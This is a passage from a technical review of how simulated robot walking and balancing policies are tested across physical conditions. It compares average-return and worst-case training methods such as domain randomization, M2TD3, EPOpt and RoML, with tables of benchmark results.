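Testers can also vary the physics directly. The simplest way is to change one parameter while keeping the others at their normal values. Suppose a robot falls only when friction is in the lowest tenth of its range and the load is in the heaviest tenth. It passes the friction sweep because the load is normal, and the load sweep because the friction is normal. With ten values of each, the robot passes all 20 tests in the two sweeps but fails one of the 100 combinations in a full grid.

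With ten parameters, sweeps that vary one parameter at a time leave 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored, according to Saltelli (2016). Scaling every range to length 1 makes the possible combinations a cube. Each sweep runs from the centre of the cube towards the middle of a face, so all the tests lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. In two dimensions that ball is a circle covering 79% of the square, but in ten dimensions it fills 0.25% of the cube, and every corner is outside it. The mistake is common in other fields. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) found that 42% of the highly cited modelling papers they reviewed did not explore the space of inputs properly.

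A full grid of ten values for each of ten parameters has ten billion combinations, which is too many to test. Software testers often use pairwise testing instead, in which every pair of values from two different parameters occurs together in at least one test. Each test of ten parameters covers 45 pairs, so a few hundred tests can cover all 4,500. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* justifies this with studies from 1999 to 2004, in which one or two parameters caused most software failures and six were enough to explain nearly all. Falls may not follow the same pattern. A robot may also fall only some of the time under a bad combination, and one test per pair could miss that.

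Yan and colleagues instead tested their walking policies along a single scale of overall uncertainty, from 0 to 1. Their results show how quickly each policy deteriorates as the physics becomes more variable, but not which combinations of mass and motor strength cause the falls.

### Slow attempts and damaging falls

Two policies with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Success* that a policy that completes 90% of a task every time and a policy that never moves both score 0%. The Toyota researchers saw the second kind of failure in one of their policies, which succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 simulated attempts at turning a cup upside down. In 89 of the 133 failures, the robot stayed in its starting pose until time ran out, so it was unlikely to break anything.

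The definition of success can also favour a robot that stands still. *PGTT* counts an episode as a failure only if it ends early because of a prohibited behaviour, so a robot that stood still for the whole episode would succeed. The paper separately reports how well the robot follows the commanded speed, and a low score on that measure would show this failure.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) proposes a way to show speed and reliability together, developed on a robot arm that moves items between bins. The method plots the share of items the robot has placed successfully within $t$ seconds. The curve rises late if the policy is slow and levels off below 100% if the policy loses items. The remaining gap is the rate of unrecoverable failures. If time runs out during an attempt, the method treats the outcome as unknown, not as a failure.

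A simpler option is to set separate limits. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a test for simulated grasping, requires a success rate of at least 92%, drops in no more than 3% of attempts, and no collisions. Dilution affects these limits too, since a policy could pass while dropping the object every time under conditions that occur 3% of the time.

### The choice of test conditions

Testers often draw their conditions from the training distribution, as the Toyota researchers did except when deliberately studying unfamiliar conditions. New draws show whether a policy has merely memorized its training cases, but rare conditions remain as rare in testing as they were in training.

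In the floor example, testing both floors equally often reverses the ranking. A's average drops to 1,550 and its success rate to 50%, while B still averages 2,900. But A's average of 1,550 does not predict its performance in a building where 2% of the floors are slippery. A tester who wants both the equally weighted average and the average for the building should report the result for each floor and how common that floor is.

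An even grid gives more weight to values that the training distribution seldom produces, but if training already draws each parameter uniformly, the grid gives no extra weight to a corner. In the Atlas R1 example, the four-parameter corner has a probability of one in 10,000 and is also one of 10,000 cells on a grid with ten values per parameter. A grid exposes a failure there only if the tester checks each cell instead of averaging over all of them.

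*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark, tested algorithms, many of them designed for robustness, under 273 disturbances. The robust methods did better on average than standard ones, but both groups deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew stronger, which an average over all 273 would not have shown.

### What tail measures cost

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding worst-case and tail measures such as CVaR for safety-critical tasks. These measures are harder to estimate than an average.

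The minimum return over many settings comes out too low when the estimates are noisy. Suppose B's true return is 2,900 in each of 1,000 physical settings, with a standard deviation of 300 between episodes, and a tester runs ten episodes in each setting. The estimates have a standard error of about 95 points, and the lowest of the 1,000 will typically be around 2,590. The tester would report a weakness of more than 300 points that doesn't exist, and adding settings would make it look worse. The tester can correct this by rerunning the worst settings with new episodes and reporting only the new results. The minimum is also useless if the set includes physically infeasible settings, because every policy fails in them.

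CVaR uses only the worst returns in a test, so at the 1% level a test of 100 episodes supplies one relevant return. At the 5% level, the same test estimates policy A's CVaR as 3,000 minus 580 for each slippery floor in the sample, up to five. The true value is 1,840. About 13% of such tests contain no slippery floor and give 3,000, which is better than B's score, and about 14% contain four or more and give 680 or less.

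Tied returns cause another problem in calculating CVaR. The textbook definition is the average of all losses at or above a percentile. For A, the worst 5% of cases include some ordinary floors, and all ordinary floors give the same return, so applying the definition literally means averaging every episode, which gives the plain mean of 2,942. The same problem arises when results are scored only as success or failure. The tester has to average exactly the worst 5% of cases, which gives 1,840 for A.

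### When the average is the right number

The average has advantages over these measures. With 100 episodes, the standard error of A's estimated mean return is about 41 points, compared with about 800 for CVaR at 5%. The average also uses every episode and doesn't require anyone to choose a tail fraction or a set of parameters.

Average return is also the correct criterion if conditions occur as often in testing as they will in use and a failure does no harm beyond the return it loses. A warehouse robot that drops a soft parcel and picks it up again loses only a few seconds. Over a year, the policy with the best average moves the most parcels, and avoiding every drop would waste time. Policy A's 42-point lead over policy B is a real gain unless each fall does harm equivalent to more than 2,100 points beyond the lost reward.

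Engineers can correct the average by giving failures a larger penalty in the return, but the average then takes more episodes to estimate and varies more between tests. Uesato and colleagues note that sample averages converge quickly when returns vary within tight limits, but not when they include rare catastrophes. If a failure subtracts a million points and happens once in 10,000 episodes, it lowers the true average by 100 points, yet about nine out of ten tests of 1,000 episodes contain no failure and miss the whole amount.

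In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) ranked 13 walking policies by their average reward on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid and checked which simulated measure predicted the ranking. Reward during training did not predict it at all. The average in a separate simulator had a rank correlation below 0.25 with the real results, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A worst-case estimate, which gives extra weight to the worst moments of the simulated walk, reached 0.55 at its best setting. In a second test, on foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, the simulated averages ranked five policies perfectly. When Khor and Weng scored stability alone, the correlation for the averages fell to −0.3, while the worst-case estimate reached as high as 0.9. This is weak evidence for the worst-case estimate, because the tests covered few policies and its best setting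 was identified only after the results were known, but it does show that a simulated average can rank policies well for one purpose and badly for another.

### Current guidance on reporting

Recent guidance deals mostly with small samples. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, observe that testers can typically run only 10 to 60 trials per condition. If testers respond to an unclear result by running a few more trials and repeating a standard test, false positives become more likely. Their sequential test is designed to let testers check the result after every trial, and it needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

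The 2026 paper by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues extends this to partial progress, scored from 0 to 1. The tester starts with the number 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by $1 + \xi(r_1 - r_0)$, where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policies and $\xi$ is a weight between 0 and 1 based on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better on average, the number has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop when it does and conclude that the new policy is better. This takes up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test. But the test compares only means, so with enough trials on the two floors, it would correctly show that A has the higher average return.

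*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines physical and simulated trials to compute a confidence interval for mean performance. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) gives a lower bound on the whole distribution of performance, which is more relevant to rare failures. Even with this bound, $N$ trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate below about $3/N$.

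*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends reporting the categories of failure and how often each occurred, with a description and video. In its example, one of six policies missed a bowl nine times, while three others never did. The Toyota researchers similarly used checklists of progress and failures. They ran 50 physical and 200 simulated trials per task, and the people scoring the physical trials did not know which policy was running.

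Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 recent papers on robot policies that take camera images and spoken or written instructions. The papers typically reported 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave a confidence interval. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) states that its means and standard deviations come without confidence intervals or statistical tests.

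Nobody seems to have counted how often papers report results for each physical setting. Abuelsamen's survey comes closest, but it counts other practices, such as stating the number of trials and the number of unfamiliar test objects. The survey also proposes that researchers run 101 trials with each type of disturbance and 101 without any before claiming that a particular disturbance reduced success. This protocol tests each disturbance separately, so it would miss failures that occur only when two disturbances are combined.

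In simulation, a tester could learn more by running 100,000 episodes with physics from the training distribution, saving the parameters and outcome of each, and publishing falls and timeouts separately, with plots for pairs of parameters. If there were no falls, the overall fall rate would be below about 0.003% with 95% confidence. If there were some, the tester could run the 100 worst settings another 1,000 times each to separate repeatable failures from chance ones. Both stages together would take 200,000 episodes, a sixth of the 1.2 million estimated above for training Kumar and colleagues' walking policy. A combination of conditions that comes up once in 100,000 draws would still have a 37% chance of never appearing in the first 100,000 episodes.

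## Simulated walking and balancing tested across grids of physical conditions

Researchers train a policy in a simulator with domain randomization, then run it at every point on a grid of masses, frictions or other parameters to find the physical conditions under which it fails. The lowest average return at any grid point is an estimate of the worst-case return. If training sampled the parameters uniformly, the average return over the whole grid is close to the training objective.

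### Nineteen tasks and two objectives

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of 19 tasks that several later papers reuse. The tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a standard set of test robots. They use a four-legged "ant", the half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a humanoid that has to stand up, and an inverted pendulum (a pole balanced on a sliding cart). Each task randomizes one, two or three parameters.

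The test grid has ten evenly spaced values per parameter, so it has 10, 100 or 1,000 points for one, two or three parameters. Tanabe and colleagues averaged the return over 30 episodes at each point and took the lowest average as the worst-case return. Because the averages are noisy, this minimum somewhat underestimates the true worst case. They trained every method ten times on every task, for 2 to 5 million simulated steps, and averaged the results.

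Domain randomization drew new physical parameters uniformly for each episode and trained the policy with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy received only the robot's current state, so it had no memory from which to infer the physics.

Their own method, M2TD3, is a form of max-min training. It keeps five guesses at the parameter setting where the current policy does worst. Each update changes the policy to raise the predicted return at the worst of the five, and moves that guess to lower the predicted return. The method replaces a guess with a new random one if it comes too close to another or is seldom the worst. After a short initial period, training episodes draw their physics from around the guesses instead of evenly from the whole range.

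M2TD3 and domain randomization differ in more than their objectives. M2TD3 trains more under difficult physics. Both methods use a network to predict returns during training, but only M2TD3's network receives the physical parameters.

These are the returns, with the higher of each pair in bold:

| Task (randomized parameters) | Average: domain randomization | Average: M2TD3 | Worst case: domain randomization | Worst case: M2TD3 |
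|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (torso mass) | **5,250** | 4,510 | 3,510 | **3,840** |
| Ant (torso, one leg) | **6,320** | 5,440 | 1,640 | **4,130** |
| Ant (torso, two legs) | **3,620** | 2,660 | −320 | **100** |
| Half-cheetah (friction) | **5,930** | 3,890 | **3,190** | 3,140 |
| Half-cheetah (friction, torso) | **5,790** | 4,350 | 2,120 | **2,610** |
| Half-cheetah (friction, torso, thigh) | **5,540** | 3,790 | **1,090** | 930 |
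| Hopper (friction) | 2,570 | **2,680** | 528 | **621** |
| Hopper (friction, torso) | 1,890 | **2,510** | 468 | **533** |
| Hopper (friction, torso, thigh) | **1,500** | 850 | 210 | **284** |
| Humanoid (torso) | **112,000** | 108,000 | **96,800** | 93,300 |
| Humanoid (torso, foot) | **106,000** | 97,000 | **73,100** | 65,000 |
| Humanoid (torso, foot, thigh) | 104,000 | **109,000** | 54,100 | **62,000** |
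| Pendulum (pole mass) | 932 | **966** | 318 | **822** |
| Pendulum (pole, cart) | **918** | 613 | 57 | **356** |
| Walker (friction) | 3,590 | **3,700** | 2,190 | **2,830** |
| Walker (friction, torso) | 4,540 | **4,720** | 2,310 | **3,140** |
| Walker (friction, torso, thigh) | **4,480** | 4,270 | 1,320 | **1,940** |
| Half-cheetah (narrower friction range) | **8,110** | 6,000 | **6,760** | 5,270 |
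| Hopper (narrower friction range) | **3,440** | 2,960 | **3,420** | 2,880 |

The ant with two random masses shows the largest contrast among the walking robots. Domain randomization averaged 6,320 points but scored only 1,640 at its worst grid point, while M2TD3 averaged 880 points less but scored 4,130 at its worst. Tanabe and colleagues also tested policies trained only at the ant's normal masses, which averaged 2,280 with a worst case of 1,590, so randomization nearly tripled the average but barely changed the worst case.

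In seven of the 19 tasks, domain randomization had the higher average and M2TD3 the higher worst case. As in the floor example, this is what we would expect if maximizing the average sacrifices performance in part of the range. In six other tasks, M2TD3 was higher on both measures. Domain randomization therefore didn't find the policy with the highest average in those tasks, so its objective alone can't explain its low worst case. Some of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, but the difference for the hopper with two parameters is clear, at 2,510 against 1,890.

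Domain randomization was ahead on both measures in the remaining six tasks. Tanabe and colleagues discuss three in which its worst case was better: the humanoid with random torso mass, though that difference is within the uncertainty, and the half-cheetah and hopper with narrower friction ranges. M2TD3 is meant to find the policy with the highest worst-case return, so it fell short of its objective in these tasks, where another policy with the same inputs had a higher one. They suggest that maximizing a worst case is generally less stable than maximizing an average, and that a high average is likely to bring a high worst case when returns vary little across the range. The hopper fits the second explanation well, since the domain-randomized policy averaged 3,440 points and earned 3,420 at its worst point.

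A worst-case objective protects a policy only if the training algorithm can optimize it, and other max-min methods did much worse. RARL, which alternates between training the policy and training an adversary, averaged −1,000 points on the ant with two random masses and had a worst case of −1,770. When Tanabe and colleagues ran their own method on DDPG, an older algorithm than TD3, its worst case on the same ant was 950, compared with 1,640 for domain randomization.

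### The pole that was too light

The pendulum shows outright failure most clearly, because the policy earns one point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 1,000. A return of 57 therefore means the pole fell after about 57 steps.

When only the pole's mass varied, it ranged from 1 to 31, with a normal value of 4.9. The domain-randomized policy balanced the pole over most of this range but did poorly at small masses. It averaged 932 points across the ten grid points, with a low of 318. One score of 318 and nine of 1,000, the maximum, would average 931.8, so the policy must have scored at or very near the maximum with every pole except the lightest. The next pole on the grid has a mass of 4.3, so the failures began somewhere between 1 and 4.3, a range that accounts for 11% of the training draws.

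Maximizing average return did not require failing with the light pole. A policy can earn at most 1,000 points with any pole, so one that balances them all has the highest possible average. A version of M2TD3 with ten guesses instead of five came close, with an average of 989 and a worst case of 907. It had the same inputs as the domain-randomized policy, so a single policy with those inputs can balance both the light pole and the heavier ones. Domain randomization failed with the light pole because its training did not reach the best possible average.

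With both pole and cart mass varying, domain randomization averaged 918 over the 100 mass combinations, with a worst case of 57. Its returns fell short of the 1,000 maximum by 8,200 in total and by no more than about 943 at any one combination, so at least nine combinations fell short. That would fit a policy that dropped the lightest pole with nearly every cart, though smaller losses at more combinations would give the same total. M2TD3 had a better worst case of 356 but averaged only 613. Judging by those four numbers alone, protecting the worst case seems to reduce the average return by a third.

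A later result contradicts that reading. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) trains a policy for one setting of the physics, searches for the setting where it does worst, trains another policy for that setting, and repeats. At each step, the controller uses the policy with the lowest predicted return among those whose simulators correctly predicted the robot's last movement. On the two-parameter pendulum, its scaled worst-case score was 2.82, against 1.00 for M2TD3 and 0.15 for domain randomization. Unscaled, that is about 1,000 points, so this controller kept the pole up at every setting on the grid.

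So all 100 settings were feasible, and M2TD3's worst case was far from the best achievable. The newer controller has slightly more information than Tanabe and colleagues' policies because it uses the last movement as well as the current state. It is not yet known whether a policy that uses only the current state could also balance every combination. If one could, the low score of domain randomization would again reflect a failure of training rather than of the objective.

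Compared with a policy trained without randomization, the same method improved the worst case of the hopper with two parameters 6.5 times as much as M2TD3 did. But it did far worse than M2TD3 on the ant with two random masses. The paper suggests that the wide range of masses caused chaotic movement, which made training too noisy.

### A policy that lost on its own training range

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) tested even more directly whether domain randomization maximizes the average. They compared several ways of training the hopper, the ant and the half-cheetah. For the half-cheetah, domain randomization multiplied the torso's mass by a factor drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5, and all friction coefficients by a factor drawn uniformly from 0.1 to 0.9. They then tested the policies on a grid over the same ranges, using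 ten training runs per method.

The half-cheetah policy trained with domain randomization averaged 3,864 points across the grid. A policy trained only at normal mass and friction averaged 5,659, even though every friction value on the grid was lower than the one it had trained on. Domain randomization raised the average for the other two robots, from 1,182 to 2,662 on the hopper and from 6,336 to 6,743 on the ant.

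The half-cheetah policy trained with domain randomization did well at low friction and badly over much of the rest of the grid. Vinitsky and colleagues hypothesize that the objective averages over the range, which lets a policy exploit one part of it at the expense of another. When they retrained the policy with friction multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5, the problem went away and domain randomization became the most robust method.

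The average scores are evidence against this explanation. The policy trained without randomization scored 1,795 points higher on the average that randomized training was meant to maximize. It was therefore the better policy by that objective, and randomized training failed to find it or anything as good. The comparison is not exact, because the test grid only approximates uniform draws and training counts later rewards less, but neither seems likely to account for a gap of almost a third. Vinitsky and colleagues also say that optimization difficulties are partly to blame. Their experiment with the new friction range cannot separate the two explanations, because it changed both the objective and the difficulty of the training.

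The neglected conditions were not rare either. Friction was drawn uniformly, so equal intervals of friction had equal weight, and the policy did so poorly outside the low-friction region that its average return was much lower. Its poor return there does not necessarily mean it fell, because the half-cheetah task has no rule that ends an episode after a fall.

The failure also depends on the set-up. In Tanabe and colleagues' tests, domain randomization raised the half-cheetah's average from 2,790 to 5,930 with TD3 and friction ranging from 0.25 to 10 times its normal value.

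### The 2022 tests repeated

In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) repeated the three-parameter tests on five of the robots, using the same ranges and 1,000-point grids, with five episodes per point and ten training runs. They also introduced a method in which an adversary changes the physics during training episodes, but only slightly from one step to the next. The version in the table adds this restriction to M2TD3 and gives the policy no extra inputs. Each cell shows the average return, then the worst case.

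| Robot | Domain randomization | M2TD3 | M2TD3 with slow changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7,501 / 20 | 5,577 / 2,323 | 7,367 / −271 |
| Half-cheetah | 6,170 / 2,211 | 4,001 / 2,032 | 8,468 / 3,287 |
| Hopper | 1,688 / 245 | 1,193 / 274 | 2,757 / 333 |
| Humanoid | 110,940 / 64,887 | 109,598 / 71,901 | 130,305 / 73,428 |
| Walker | 4,611 / 1,318 | 4,311 / 2,214 | 5,071 / 2,604 |

Domain randomization had a higher average than M2TD3 on all five robots and a lower worst case on four of them. Despite this apparent trade-off, the third method beat domain randomization on both measures for every robot except the ant, so domain randomization had not reached the best average available on those four robots. It also fell short of the best average on Vinitsky and colleagues' half-cheetah, by at least 2,300 points.

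The ant is the best candidate for a real trade-off between average and worst-case return. Both methods with an average above 7,000 had a worst case near or below zero, while M2TD3 had a lower average but reached 2,323 at its worst point. Another of Zouitine and colleagues' results complicates this. A policy trained with the slow-changing adversary and given the true masses as an input averaged 7,740, but its worst case was only 121.

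Missing information about the physics cannot explain that low point, because a policy given the masses could in principle act like M2TD3's policy at the bad settings and use a faster behaviour everywhere else. Either the network was too small to represent both behaviours or training did not find them. Domain randomization may have failed to combine the two behaviours for the same reasons, although its policy also had to act without being given the masses.

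Absolute scores vary widely between studies. On the three-parameter ant, domain randomization averaged 3,620 in 2022 and 7,501 in 2024, and M2TD3's worst case was 100 in 2022 and 2,323 in 2024. Both studies used the same parameter ranges and number of training steps. Differences in software probably explain the gap, and they affected scores about as much as changing the objective did.

M2TD3 also did badly in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which varied parameters such as mass, friction and gravity one at a time and found both M2TD3 and domain randomization less robust than its own method. Even under normal physics, M2TD3 scored 362 on the hopper, compared with 2,316 for domain randomization and 2,999 for a standard algorithm without randomization. A low worst-case score for M2TD3 is therefore weak evidence that a setting is hard.

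Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) released *RRLS*, a benchmark with six MuJoCo tasks and standard parameter ranges for training and testing, to make such comparisons easier to reproduce.

### Wider and narrower training ranges

Widening the training range covers more of the conditions a robot might meet, but can make a policy worse under those it already handled. In Tanabe and colleagues' half-cheetah tasks, domain randomization with friction between 0.1 and 3.0 had an average return of 8,110 and a worst-case return of 6,760. Raising the upper limit to 4.0 reduced these to 5,930 and 3,190.

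The added friction values may be harder, so some drop was likely. But the narrower range makes up 74% of the wider one, so a policy that kept its average of 8,110 there and scored zero at higher friction would average about 6,000 over the wider range. By this rough estimate, training on the added values brought no overall gain.

The hopper's worst case fell further, from 3,420 to 528, when the upper limit on friction rose from 2.0 to 3.0. The worst case for policies trained only at the normal friction of 1.0 fell similarly, from 2,840 to 400, so their failures occurred at high friction, where a search concentrated on slippery ground would have missed them.

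In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of ranges for TOCABI, a 180 cm humanoid weighing about 100 kg. Their policies have memory, unlike those in the MuJoCo tests. They trained the policies in one simulator and measured the error in forward speed in another, with the robot's parameters at their normal values and a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s.

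| Training ranges | Mass of each body part | Motor strength | Delay | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | ±20% | ±10% | up to 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | ±40% | ±20% | up to 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | ±60% | ±30% | up to 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The intermediate ranges gave the smallest error. Cha and colleagues attribute the larger error of very wide ranges to the cautious behaviour that the policy learns to cope with them. The narrow ranges probably did worst because they prepared the policy less well for a new simulator. This comparison measures walking under ordinary conditions and does not measure how the three policies behave at the edges of their ranges.

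Cha and colleagues tested the policy trained with the reference ranges under randomized physics, in 2,048 simulated episodes of 20 seconds each. Under the physics it had trained on, it succeeded in 94.1% of episodes and failed in 120. With the ranges about 10% wider, its success rate was 89.5%. The researchers also trained a second policy without randomizing mass or friction. Instead, a small random neural network generated new disturbances to the joint torques for each episode. The second policy failed in only 6 of 2,048 episodes under the first policy's training ranges.

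Most of the 120 failures therefore happened under conditions that another policy could handle. Some may have had little to do with rare physical conditions, because the test also included sensor noise and pushes. Cha and colleagues don't break down the failures by mass, friction or motor strength, so it is unclear whether they cluster at one combination of extreme values or spread over the whole range.

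### What a grid leaves out

A grid can cover only a few parameters. Tanabe and colleagues needed 30,000 episodes to test one policy on three of them. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, so the test could take six times as many simulated steps as training the policy. Each further parameter would multiply the number of episodes by ten.

Testing only three parameters also limits how rare a failure the grid can reveal. With uniform draws, each cell of a 1,000-point grid represents roughly one training episode in 1,000. The pendulum's light poles made up as much as a ninth of its training episodes. These tests therefore provide little evidence about extreme combinations of parameters that occur once in 100,000 training draws.

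The grid spacing is also coarse. On the pendulum grid, no pole has a mass between 1 and 4.3, so the test cannot show whether the policy fails only at the end of the range or almost up to the normal mass of 4.9. The test would also miss a narrow band of failures between two grid points. Testers can add points around a failure they have found, but this does not help them find a band that the original grid missed.

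An evenly spaced grid also doesn't reflect how likely each setting is on a real machine. The ant's front left leg has a normal mass of 0.04, and the grid runs from 0.01 to 3.0. The second value is 0.34, so nine of the ten values make the leg more than eight times as heavy as normal, and the last makes it 75 times as heavy. A worst case among those nine settings would apply to an ant that nobody would build. To estimate the risk to a particular robot, engineers would need measured ranges for its parts and loads, and an estimate of how often the extremes occur together.

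## Are the failures avoidable? The same physics with a different objective

Tanabe and colleagues' comparison could not isolate the effect of the objective, because M2TD3 also differs from domain randomization in other ways. A more direct test keeps the simulator, the network and the parameter ranges fixed and changes only the training objective. If a policy trained for its worst cases then stays upright where a policy trained for average return falls, staying upright was physically possible, and the remaining explanations for the fall are the objective and the training process.

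As in the grid tests, average return helps to show whether the failures come from the objective or the training process. If the policy that stays upright has a lower average return than the one that falls, that suggests the objective is the cause, while a higher average suggests the training process.

The result is harder to interpret when the new policy falls under the same physical conditions. Avoiding a fall may be impossible under those conditions, or the new training method may work badly.

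### Training on the worst tenth of episodes

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, ran this comparison on a simulated one-legged hopper. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of dynamics parameters from the training distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode on each set.
3. Keep the episodes with the lowest returns, up to a chosen fraction ε of the 240.
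4. Update the policy on those episodes alone.

With ε = 1 the algorithm keeps all 240 episodes, which is ordinary domain randomization. With ε = 0.1 it keeps 24 and approximately maximizes CVaR at 10%. Starting with a small ε made learning unstable, because updates on bad episodes mostly teach the policy what to avoid and give it little chance to discover good movements. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 updates, then switched to the chosen ε for another 100.

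The hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia changed from episode to episode. At each step the hopper earned its forward speed plus one point for staying up, minus a small charge for effort. A fall ended the episode, which otherwise lasted 1,000 steps. These are the returns on a grid of test settings:

| ε | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
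|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
| 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 | 3,567 |
| 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 | 3,483 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 | 3,396 |
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 | 3,083 |
| No randomization | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 | 3,272 |

Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduced the mean return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Rajeswaran and colleagues give a return of 2,500 as a rough threshold for hopping through a whole episode without falling. By that threshold, the policy trained for average return failed in more than a quarter of the test, and the one trained with ε = 0.1 failed in 5% to 10% of it. A policy with the same network and inputs could therefore have avoided most of the failures.

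The 5th percentile recovered only partially, rising from 1,198 to 1,618, still well below the mark. Lowering ε further to 0.05 barely raised it and reduced the mean by another 6%. Each update then relied on 12 episodes, so noise may have been part of the reason.

More training data cannot explain the improvement. Both policies ran 48,000 episodes, but the one trained with ε = 0.1 learned from only 26,400 of them. Its median and 90th percentile were 5% to 6% lower than the policy trained for average return. Policies A and B differed in a similar way on the two floors.

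The failures would be rarer in training than in the test, because training drew each parameter from a bell curve and the test used an even grid. About 3.4% of training draws fell in the lightest tenth of the mass range. Mass and friction were both in their lowest tenths about once in 900 draws, compared with once in 100 on the grid. The policy trained for average return therefore had a higher average return under the training conditions than its grid results suggest.

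The reported means may also be unreliable, because the one for ε = 1 is inconsistent with its percentiles. Given those percentiles, a mean of 3,224 would require the top tenth of returns to average more than 5,100, although the 90th percentile is only 3,604. Either one of the figures is wrong or the mean and the percentiles describe different sets of returns. The average over the grid may not have fallen at all. The 5% drop in the median is better evidence of how much the protection reduced returns in ordinary settings.

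Selecting on one episode per setting also confuses difficult physics with bad luck. A hopper with ordinary mass and friction can end up among the worst 24 because of a chance fall. If a hopper happens to survive difficult physics, the algorithm can discard that episode, even though it contains the actions that worked.

### Worst episodes and worst settings

The difference between bad luck and bad physics also affects the math of training. Policy-gradient methods make the actions in an episode more likely if its return was above a baseline, usually a prediction of the return, and less likely if it was below. When training maximizes the average return, the choice of baseline changes the noise in the updates but not their average direction.

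That freedom disappears when training maximizes CVaR over episodes. Let $R$ be the return of an episode, $q$ the return that cuts off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, and $P_\theta$ the probability of the episode under a policy with weights $\theta$. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, \mathbf{1}_{R \le q}\,(R - q)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta \,\big],$$

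where the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{R \le q}$ is 1 for the worst episodes and 0 for the rest. The baseline has to be $q$ itself. A change in the policy changes how many episodes fall below the old cutoff, so the cutoff moves, and only this baseline accounts for the movement correctly. With any other baseline the updates are biased and can even point in the opposite direction. EPOpt uses a fitted prediction of returns as its baseline and accepts some bias.

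Greenberg and colleagues proved that the problem disappears when training maximizes CVaR over physical settings. The policy affects how often the robot falls on a slippery floor, but not how often the simulator draws one. The worst 5% of settings therefore always account for 5% of the draws, even if different settings make up that 5% during training. The gradient then averages over all episodes in those settings, good and bad, and points in the right direction with any baseline.

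Suppose a robot runs ten episodes on a slippery floor, falls in seven, and happens to take short steps and stay up in the other three. CVaR over episodes may keep only the seven falls. $R - q$ is never positive for these episodes, so the updates can only make them less likely. CVaR over settings keeps all ten episodes, so the updates can also make the short steps more likely.

The proof assumes that training can identify the worst settings, which takes several runs on each. Greenberg and colleagues' simpler algorithm, CVaR-ML, used one run of two episodes per setting, so luck still affected which settings it selected. It also discarded 95% of its data. On the half-cheetah tasks, it failed to learn. With random body mass, its average return over the worst 5% of settings was 38, compared with 1,072 for ordinary training. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that this may be because few episodes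 were left for each update.

### Practising hard settings more often

RoML, the paper's main algorithm, avoids this waste by changing which settings the simulator draws. After each batch of episodes, it shifts the sampling distribution towards the fifth of the settings with the lowest returns. The next batch contains more settings like these, and the policy trains on every episode. In the simulated robot tasks, a fifth of each batch still came from the original distribution, so that the policy kept training on ordinary physics.

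The algorithm also estimates the return that marks off the worst 5% of settings under the original distribution. It corrects this estimate for the oversampling, which keeps the sampler aimed at the whole worst 5% instead of the single worst setting. If the policy becomes equally good in every setting, nothing pushes the sampler towards particular settings. In the Khazad-Dum problem, the sampler drifted back to the original distribution of rain once the agent had switched to the longer path.

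Greenberg and colleagues compared RoML with ordinary training in 18 experiments, with the same network and settings for the underlying algorithm and 30 training runs each. Fourteen of the experiments varied physics, and the other four varied a target speed or location. These are some of the results for physics, using the VariBAD algorithm except in the last row, which uses another algorithm for adaptive policies called PEARL:

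| Randomized physics | Worst 5%: ordinary | Worst 5%: RoML | Mean: ordinary | Mean: RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah: mass | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| Half-cheetah: mass, head size, damping | 835 | 935 | 1,616 | 1,582 |
| Half-cheetah: ten properties | 1,126 | 1,227 | 1,893 | 1,819 |
| Humanoid: mass | 1,283 | 1,378 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
| Ant: mass | 1,370 | 1,385 | 1,473 | 1,475 |
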